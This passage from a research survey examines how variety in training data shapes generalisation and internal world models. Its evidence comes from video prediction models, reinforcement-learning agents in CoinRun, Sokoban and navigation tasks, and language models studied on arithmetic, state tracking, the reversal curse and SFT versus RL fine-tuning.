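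A weakness of this comparison is that V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differed in their training data and other parts of their objectives. A later result suggests that these differences matter. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a pixel-prediction model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The model receives one full frame and 10 per cent of the patches of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model mainly has to infer what has moved.

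Aw and colleagues then used the model without further training. To find an object's boundaries, they shifted one small patch of it in the input and observed which other pixels the model moved with it. This works only if the model represents which parts of a scene move together. On a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports objects, the model scored close to 100 per cent in almost every category. V-JEPA2, the successor to V-JEPA, did equally well after its usual training but not when trained on the children's videos.

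When Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames, the model became substantially worse at tracking motion, judging depth and separating objects. They note that the usual VideoMAE training is closer to this version. VideoMAEv2's poor results may therefore come partly from how it hides information, not just from predicting pixels. Part of the gain also came from how Aw and colleagues extracted answers. With a simpler method, their model performed roughly as well as other models that learn without labels.

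The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the test with the hand covers very short events and leaves out hidden objects, on which V-JEPA did well. Predicting pixels also produces blurred images when several futures are possible, and this problem is worse over longer periods. Still, a model can evidently learn a good deal about how objects move by predicting pixels, provided the task requires working out the motion.

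A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well as the main model on most tasks. Training it on the videos roughly in order of the child's age made little difference, so this experiment provides no evidence that a natural curriculum helps.

### Where images and sequences disagree

In both fields, networks tend to learn the simplest solution first. This helped the linear-regression networks generalise, but in the image experiments the simplest solution was often the shortcut. To predict the effect of this tendency, researchers need to know which solution is simpler for that network and form of input.

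The amount of variety a network needs also seems to differ between fields. In the regression experiments, the number of tasks required grew far more slowly than the number needed to cover every possibility. The image classifiers became reliable only when trained on more than three-quarters of all combinations. If that share applied to ten attributes with ten values each, the training data would need 7.5 billion combinations, but it may not apply, because Uselis and colleagues varied only two labelled attributes. The video models of Kang and colleagues improved greatly with 30 of 70 sets of objects (43 per cent).

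Evidence about what the networks represent is weaker for video than for sequences. Kang and colleagues judged their models only by the models' generated videos. The taxi network trained on random walks also failed in unfamiliar conditions, even though its internals contained an accurate map. A video model that speeds up a slow ball may have no general representation of speed, or it may represent the speed correctly but fail to use it when generating the next frames. Probing for a representation of speed and then editing it would help distinguish these two possibilities.

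## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike the video models, which learned from existing recordings, a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting. An agent that always dies at the first obstacle therefore gets no practice with the second. What the agent learns about its world depends on which tasks it gets and how far it can already progress in them.

### How many levels an agent needs

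Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps of play in each case. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. Some agents had a small three-layer vision network and others a deeper one:

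| Training levels | Small network, training levels solved | Small network, new levels solved | Deeper network, training levels solved | Deeper network, new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, agents with a small network and agents with a deeper one were both nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network's score on new levels came within two points of its training score after training on 4,000 levels, and the small network's did so only after 16,000. In a maze game, even the deeper network scored 12 points lower on new mazes than on its training mazes after training on 16,000, and the gap closed at about 128,000.

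Every run had the same number of steps, so agents trained on more levels practised each one less. An agent trained on 100 levels had about 2.6 million steps per level, while one trained on 16,000 levels had 16,000 steps on each. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater variety and how much from less repetition.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent returned to the first level whenever it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost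 nothing that worked on other levels.

In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, acting at random some of the time improved agents' scores on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting such as weight decay. However, the runs with random actions were twice as long as those with weight decay. A likely reason for the improvement is that a random action takes the agent off its practised route, so a memorised sequence of moves stops working.

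Training on more levels can also raise an agent's score on the training levels themselves, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. In a harder version of CoinRun with many scattered coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to a natural curriculum, in which agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

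None of these scores shows whether a CoinRun agent is heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level.

### How the environment presents a task

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed", then tested them on new combinations of familiar words. In a simulated room, an agent practised lifting all the objects but putting only some of them on a bed or tray. When tested, it could put the others there more than 90 per cent of the time. The task was easier than it would be for a robot, because lifting worked the same way for every object.

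Negation was harder. The agent learned to find every object by name, but it practised instructions of the form "find something that is not a box" with only some of the names. Each trial offered two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time. With 6 practised names, the agent was right on 40 per cent of negations of the other names, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Its accuracy rose to 60 per cent with 40 practised names and 78 per cent with 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent with few names had learned which objects each negated phrase referred to in training, rather than a general rule for "not".

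The agent's viewpoint also mattered. In a harder version of the putting task, agents practised putting only three objects on the bed and were tested on seven others. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time in a grid world viewed from above, and 63 per cent in a 3D room viewed through the agent's eyes. When Hill and colleagues gave the grid-world agent a small window centred on itself, its success rate rose to 60 per cent, although the window made the training task harder. An object two squares to the agent's left always appears in the same place in this window, whereas from a fixed viewpoint it can appear almost anywhere in the picture, and the agent has to learn to recognise the relation in each position. Hiding part of the room without centring the view did not help as much.

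An agent that could walk up to objects was right every time on new combinations of colour and shape. A classifier with nearly the same network, trained on single screenshots, was right 80 per cent of the time. Movement gave the agent more varied views of the same objects. But part of the difference may come from the classifier's poorer images, since it also did slightly worse in training, perhaps because it saw the objects only from a distance.

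Hill and colleagues then designed a task that agents could learn with or without instructions. Agents generalised well above chance in both conditions, so language was probably not the main cause of generalisation in this task. Language made a much larger difference in tasks that depend on relations between objects.

### Finding the odd one out

In Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, an agent had to pick the one object out of four that was unique in some respect. Suppose the objects are these:

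| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple | Triangle | Striped |
| 2 | Green | Triangle | Plain |
| 3 | Purple | Pentagon | Striped |
| 4 | Purple | Pentagon | Plain |

Object 2 is correct because no other object is green. In another episode, the green object may be wrong, so an agent cannot succeed by learning which colours or shapes bring reward. It must also compare all four objects, because object 3 is the only pentagon among the first three, but the fourth is also a pentagon.

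Lampinen and colleagues gave some agents an extra output that had to predict a sentence. When the agent was next to an object, the sentence described it, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose, the sentence explained the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the sentence listed the features the object shared with others. The prediction error served only as an auxiliary loss. The agents did not receive the sentences as input and did not need them in the test.

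| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out in a 2D grid | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Odd one out in a 3D room | 29.5% | 92.7% |
| Experiments, easy levels | 24.0% | 96.9% |
| Experiments, hard levels | 24.6% | 90.5% |

A random choice among four objects is right 25 per cent of the time, and by that standard agents without explanations learned little or nothing except in the 2D grid. There, they learned to find an object with a unique position, partly learned colour and mostly failed to learn shape and texture. They made some progress on shape and texture when no other feature was relevant. Easier features therefore seem to have held back learning of the harder ones, as in the image experiments.

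The controls rule out several simple reasons for the benefit:

- Sentences drawn at random from other rooms did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to predict.
- Sentences about the right room that ignored what the agent was doing led to much slower learning in the 2D grid and none in the experiment tasks.
- Training agents to reconstruct the whole image was neither necessary nor sufficient, though the image contains far more information than a sentence.
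- Giving the explanations as input did not help. It was harmful when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because it could copy them.
- Adding practice episodes in which the agent had to choose, say, the red object did not help either.

### Why the extra loss changes which feature the agent uses

In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the same reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55 per cent of the time, by shape 24 per cent and by texture 15 per cent.

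Lampinen and colleagues then trained agents with explanations that mentioned only one of the three features. Agents given colour explanations chose by colour 96 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 88 per cent for shape and 86 per cent for texture. The rewards had not changed, so the auxiliary loss alone determined which rule the agents learned.

The network's design suggests how this happened. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts sentences read from the same memory. To predict the word "triangle", the network has to store the object's shape there in an easily read form, and a small change to the weights is then enough to base choices on it. Without the explanations, colour is the easiest feature to extract, and once choosing by colour earns full reward, there is little pressure to learn anything else. The timing fits this account, because the agents learned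 to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task.

The availability of features is probably not the whole explanation. Choosing the red object on request also requires an agent to recognise colours, yet practising this did not help, possibly because the agent could check each object for redness and forget everything else. The odd-one-out task requires it to remember every feature of every object. In the 3D room, sentences that only described objects worked about as well as the full set, which suggests remembering features was the main obstacle. Lampinen and colleagues did not edit the agents' activations, so they did not test this explanation causally.

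The explanations also contain much of the answer. People who write "uniquely horizontal-striped" already know that uniqueness matters, and they could not write such explanations for a problem that nobody understands. Lampinen and colleagues note that more data might make explanations unnecessary, but their experiments show that an agent trained on reward alone can fail to learn a relation it has the capacity to learn.

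### Agents that have to experiment

In the experiment tasks, the agent was not told which feature determined the reward. Each episode had four trials, and this feature stayed the same throughout. In the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand once to change an object's colour, shape or texture. In the last trial, it had no wand, and the reward for a correct choice was ten times larger. One object was now unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

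On easy levels, all the objects started out the same, so the agent could make one unique by changing it, then pick it. On hard levels, the objects came in pairs, such as two red and two blue. If the agent turned a red object blue, the other red one became unique, and the agent had to pick that one. If it got a reward, colour was the feature that mattered.

Agents trained to predict explanations learned to discover the relevant feature by acting, while agents trained without explanations stayed at chance. The explanations in this version named the hidden feature, for example "the dimension is shape", so the agents practised inferring it directly. The test was still demanding because the agents received no explanations during it. Sentences that only described objects produced no learning on the hard levels.

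### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Reward alone can also lead an agent to build a model of its surroundings. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated houses. Each agent received only the goal's coordinates, its own position and the direction it was facing, all measured relative to where it started. Its network was an ordinary recurrent network with no mapping component.

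The agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in houses new to them, and their routes were about 63 per cent as efficient as the shortest possible. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits reached only 46 per cent efficiency, even with advance information about which way to turn at each wall. The agents' performance improved as their memory was extended to the last 1,000 steps, and they almost never succeeded when they could use only the current step.

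Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by copying it into a second blind agent at the end of a trip. This agent repeated the trip with 85 per cent efficiency. It left out detours and sometimes cut through places the first agent had never visited. Its efficiency was 13 points lower when it started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. The memory was equally useful for the return trip, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat.

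A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory, including some places the agent had not visited. This network had learned what houses usually look like, so it could infer a second wall from the first. The memory held little about loops that had brought the agent no closer to the goal, which suggests that the agents mainly remembered what helped them reach it.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of network in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned nearly perfect shortest paths there but failed every trip in a new house. With fixed coordinates, the agent's position and its goal are enough to determine the best move, so a table of stored moves works. In the main experiment, coordinates started afresh on every trip, so the same coordinates could mark a doorway on one trip and a wall on the next. The agent had to discover the walls by bumping into them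 and remember where they were. Because the comparison changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, it cannot show whether many houses would have been enough with fixed coordinates.

The evidence that agents with sight form maps was mixed. Floor plans produced from a trained agent's memory were better than those from an untrained agent's by one measure and worse by another. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps form only when there is no easier solution. An agent with a camera can look at a wall when it gets there, much as a transformer can look back at earlier turns instead of keeping a running summary.

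### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Even without inner walls, an 8×8 board allows about 310 billion ways to place the boxes and targets on separate squares, too many to store a response to each. A move can also have consequences many steps later.

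In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 levels using model-free training, which means the agents had no separate module for predicting the effects of their actions. The network's memory was a grid matching the board, and the network updated it three times before each move. The best agent solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a design with a built-in module for simulating the future. On a harder set of levels, agents solved about 5 per cent more when they were made to wait before their first move, as one would expect if the network used the time to plan.

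Guez and colleagues also varied network size and the number of training levels separately. With 10,000 levels, a larger network did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a smaller network did 33.5 points worse. By this measure, the larger network memorised less. It also did about three times as much computation, so its advantage could come from the extra weights, the extra computation, or both.

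Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a model-free agent trained to push boxes onto targets. They used linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predictions from the activation probes formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when the initial route was blocked.

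To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They edited the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as planned. In levels where the routes were paths for the agent to walk, it took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In levels where the routes were paths for pushing a box, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits of similar size in random directions worked at most about a third of the time.

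*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found evidence in the weights of a Sokoban network that its plans rely on a representation of what a push does, not just on stored patterns. Certain parts of the network's memory each represent pushes in one direction. The weights connecting them encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of how actions change the board. The network uses these weights to extend a route square by square. At an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

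This meets the definition of a relational world model better than a probe result alone could, because the network represents the effects of actions and uses them to choose what to do. However, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that an agent could push boxes through zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15 but could not find the whole route on larger ones. On most sets of levels, waiting two to four extra steps helped somewhat, and waiting longer gave no further benefit.

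The architecture probably made the model easier to learn. The network uses the same weights at every square, so what it learns about a push in one place applies everywhere. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory solved only 74 per cent of new levels. However, Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a more common design. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

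The blind agents needed a model of the layout because they could not see the walls, while the Sokoban agents could see the whole board and needed a model of what later pushes would do. In both tasks, the situation changed too much between episodes for stored moves to work.

### Choosing the training tasks automatically

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) compared ways of selecting training tasks in a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has its own rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory from one trial to the next.

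The finished agent improved over successive trials on most new tasks, at about the same rate as human players on 30 tasks that the team had designed by hand. The team then varied one part of the training at a time:

- *Task selection*. One method kept only tasks on which the agent's scores met certain conditions, including a comparison with doing nothing. Another favoured tasks with high estimated regret. Both did much better than random selection, and both began with simpler tasks and moved to more complex ones as the agent improved.
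- *Number of tasks*. Agents did better on new tasks when the pool held 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. The difference was greater for a larger network, which suggests that large networks overfit more to the smaller pool.
- *Memory*. A plain recurrent network adapted poorly. Adding attention to past activations recovered most of the advantage of a transformer of the same total size. Longer memories also helped.
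- *Network size*. Networks with more weights did better, especially on the tasks where agents scored lowest and when they had more trials.

These ablations are more informative than a comparison of two finished agents, but several things still changed together. The larger pool had 12.5 times as many physical layouts and 10 times as many sets of goals and rules, so the result does not show which kind of variety helped. Larger networks trained for the same number of steps as smaller ones, so they used more computation. When the team accounted for this, the largest network was not always the best choice. Selecting tasks by the agent's progress also changes how hard the tasks are, but this method still outperformed random selection when both used the same amount of computation.

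The team used one random seed for each ablation because it had found little variation between seeds. It also warns against comparing scores across its experiments, whose settings differed.

In a separate comparison, the team found that simple environments could limit the benefit of a larger network. Adding tasks may therefore help little if they all require the same few skills, and an agent could learn less from 25 billion tasks on flat ground than from a smaller set with varied terrain.

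The scores show which changes made the agents more competent, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents learned about each task. An agent that finds a working combination of objects and then repeats it may have inferred the rule or only remembered which objects to fetch. Either could improve its score, because every trial of a task starts from the same state except for the direction the agent faces.

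## Evidence from language models trained on natural text

Researchers can list every level a game-playing agent has trained on, but they can rarely list all the text a large language model has trained on, because there is so much of it and developers mostly don't publish it. Training a second model on more or less varied text to measure the effect of variety is usually too expensive.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) explains why even simple successes are hard to interpret. A model that can say where Abraham Lincoln was born may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have memorised the answer from seeing the same question in training. Deleting the question from the training data wouldn't rule out memorisation, because the data could still contain it in French or in broken English.

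Researchers examine the internals of trained models, or they teach models invented facts that no earlier text could have contained. Studies of internals rarely show which data produced a mechanism. Experiments with invented facts let researchers vary the data, but models may not learn from ordinary text in the same way.

### Arithmetic from many rough rules

The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 used one compact method for every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparable method in four general language models and instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Their main example is Llama3-8B, which had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

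In this model, a few attention units copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feedforward blocks in the second half of the network build up the answer. About 200 neurons per block (1.5 per cent) account for most of the performance on each operation. Many respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

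A simplified example shows how such rules can give an exact answer. The range from 150 to 180 comes from the real neuron, and the other three rules are made up:

| Candidate answer | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | From 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 163 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
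| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The network can apply each rule without doing the exact subtraction. The result must be even because 226 and 68 are both even, and the ranges follow from the rounded subtraction 230 − 70 = 160. Many numbers satisfy each rule, but only 158 satisfies all four. If the last rule did not respond, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules that people can recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum. Sums the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less, so the errors did not come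 from a shortage of rules.

About 500,000 subtractions have numbers and results between 0 and 1,000. The model handles them with some 3,200 important neurons whose rules overlap, not with a table of memorised answers. It also doesn't use the method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length.

The researchers also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved during training and published. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied mainly on the heuristics, and later copies showed no switch to a different method like the one in grokking. But all four models process numbers such as 226 as single tokens, so they don't receive the digits separately. A model that does might learn something closer to column subtraction.

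### Tracking a changing situation

Other experiments have found more systematic mechanisms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a task like following cups in a shell game. The model reads up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and must give their order after each shuffle.

Some models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two has the same effect as one larger reordering, so a network can work out that reordering without knowing which cup started where. One layer combines shuffles in pairs, the next combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because 2⁷ = 128. This method represents how actions combine to change the state, as a relational world model must.

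Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. For three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. They then combined shuffles to find the remaining information. These models generally began to fail at shorter sequence lengths than the models that only combined shuffles.

Copies of the same model could learn either method when only the order of the training data differed. Pythia models already trained on natural text tended to combine shuffles directly, while those starting from random weights tended to use the odd-or-even rule. A curriculum could also change which method a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained the text-trained models to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even, these models consistently switched to the odd-or-even rule.

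The researchers leave open whether language models use either mechanism to follow situations described in ordinary text. Their models also received the correct order after every shuffle, which ordinary text doesn't provide. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the task into computer code that reveals the state only at occasional print commands. Transformers failed at this version, while some recurrent networks did very well.

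### Maps that a model forms but does not use

A language model can also form a map of a new world from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave four openly available models the sequence of words visited on a long random walk over it. As the walk went on, the models' activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until the distances between the words' activations roughly matched their distances on the grid.

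The models could usually continue the walk with a valid neighbour if they did so immediately. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply. The activations matched the grid equally well in both versions.

In a second task, the prompt contained the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The models reached about 40 per cent accuracy on a 4×4 grid and did worse on most other layouts. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain the low accuracy. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

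Models that write out their reasoning did better, but not reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues examined did use its map, but it had trained on one city for billions of tokens, so its later layers had ample opportunity to learn to use it. A network gets no such training with a map that it forms within a prompt. Lepori and colleagues suggest that such a map may also form too late in the network for earlier layers to use, much like the facts that small transformers could not reach when they had to combine two.

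### Facts that work in only one direction

Facts learned in training can be hard to use too. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", each in 30 different wordings. Some facts always gave the name first and others always gave the description first. Asked about the facts in each direction, the largest model scored as follows:

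| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model trained on facts stated in one order was tested in the reverse order, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more facts and extra examples stated in both orders did not help. Models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the failure doesn't come from an inability to reason about identity.

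The training objective probably explains much of this. Predicting the next token in a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains the network to continue from the name, but not to produce the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact, greatly reduced the problem.

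Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence because they didn't know how often each fact appeared in each direction in GPT-4's training text.

### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning directly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data (further training that changes the weights). On Berglund's invented celebrities, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly when they were in the prompt and almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had ended training sentences,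 whatever the question.

They also built a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. A document might say that "gruds" are "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", and the model would be tested on whether gruds are rony. Learning from the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on the whole, but the gap was smaller. Fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to connect eagles with birds.

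The researchers then had a language model write out inferences from the training documents. It rephrased and reversed each sentence and, with the other documents in its prompt, drew conclusions from several documents combined. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts from near zero to about the level of learning from the prompt. On the nonsense categories, it often did better than learning from the prompt. Questions about a category remained difficult when training had given only one fact about it.

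The added text contained no new facts about the invented worlds, but it could directly state what the test would ask. After this training, a model could answer a reversed question without having to reverse the fact, because an earlier model had already reversed it. The result shows that restating knowledge explicitly makes it usable, but it does not show that fine-tuning taught a general rule for reversing facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one language model, and the nonsense words may have made learning from the prompt harder than real words would have.

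### Restating a fact in different forms

Allen-Zhu and Li had more control over the data because they trained models from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. After training on every biography, the models received further training on questions about half the people, followed by a test on the other half. The results depended on how the biographies varied:

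| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the same order of facts for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings in the usual order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Even with a single biography per person, the models could recite the training text almost perfectly. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the data did not make the facts usable.

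Probes showed why. When each person had one biography with the details in a fixed order, a probe could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time from the activations just after the name, but almost always from those just before the employer appeared. The model had stored the employer as something that followed the earlier details, roughly "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name doesn't supply those details. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled details, the text before the employer varied but the name stayed the same, and the probe could identify the employer from the name almost every time.

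Training on biographies and questions together from the start also worked. Models trained this way correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half of the people, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. These models were small and trained on artificial data, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that such models store and use facts in much the same way as large ones.

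The shuffled biographies also help explain why Berglund's 30 wordings did not produce reversals. All the wordings of a fact kept the name and description in the same order, so the model could learn from them to produce the description from the name in many contexts, but not the name from the description.

### Variation in one thing and generalisation in another

In *Rich data drive generalization*, a commentary published in July 2026, Lampinen argues that variety can help even when it seems unrelated to the generalisation being tested. One example is Misra and Mahowald's study of a rare English construction, such as "a beautiful five days". Models trained without the construction could learn it partly from related phrases, and they learned it better when the words in those phrases varied. Variation in words thus improved generalisation to a new grammatical structure.

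Lampinen therefore suggests that some of the benefit attributed to larger datasets may come from their greater variety. Size can be a poor guide to variety. One standard collection of training text contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times, and those repeats added over 3.5 million words but almost no variety.

More variety does not always make results better or more predictable. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of how models learn grammatical rules, found that high diversity favoured general rules over memorised examples, while intermediate diversity made the outcome unstable. In the biography experiment, shuffling the sentences in each person's single biography lowered accuracy from 9.7 to 4.4 per cent. The reversal experiments also show that wide variety in wording may not help with a different kind of generalisation.

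Variation may help mainly when it makes an easier pattern unreliable, which would make these cases consistent. Varied words stop a model from tying a grammatical structure to particular phrases, and shuffled sentences stop it from tying an employer to a birth date. Paraphrases that always start with the name leave the one-way pattern intact. However, Lampinen points out that researchers still need better theories of how diversity affects generalisation.

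### Learning from examples or from rewards

After training a language model on general text, developers usually train it further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for answers it generates itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter model.

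One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied. With a king, an 8 and two 3s, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 24, but under the test rule that sum comes to 27, and the model needs something like (13 − 8 + 3) × 3 = 24.

The other task was to follow directions through city streets. Models trained with compass directions, such as "northwest", had to switch to "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the colour of the cards and the cities in the photographs:

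| Change in the test | Before the compared training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for direction words count single steps, not whole routes. Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already received some supervised training.

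The paper's title overstates these results. Reinforcement learning made no progress on the card task without the initial supervised stage, because the original model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. It also failed to restore performance on the changed rule when it started from a model with too much supervised training. On the text version of the card task, the gain was about 6 points when the model could make ten attempts with feedback from an automatic checker, but only 0.5 points with one attempt, so some of the benefit depended on checking and revision.

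Later studies attribute much of the failure of supervised training to the data. The supervised models had trained with a single rule, so they could get every training answer right while ignoring the sentence that stated the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut. When they also included written reasoning in the example answers, supervised training matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on their tests, including on problems harder than those in training.

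The comparison also depends on when researchers stop training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long written solutions and found that performance in other subjects first fell, then recovered and improved. Researchers who stopped early could mistake the temporary fall for a permanent failure. The gains depended on the quality of the solutions and the ability of the original model, and safety results got worse. In November 2026, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reported that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if there is enough data from a suitable source.

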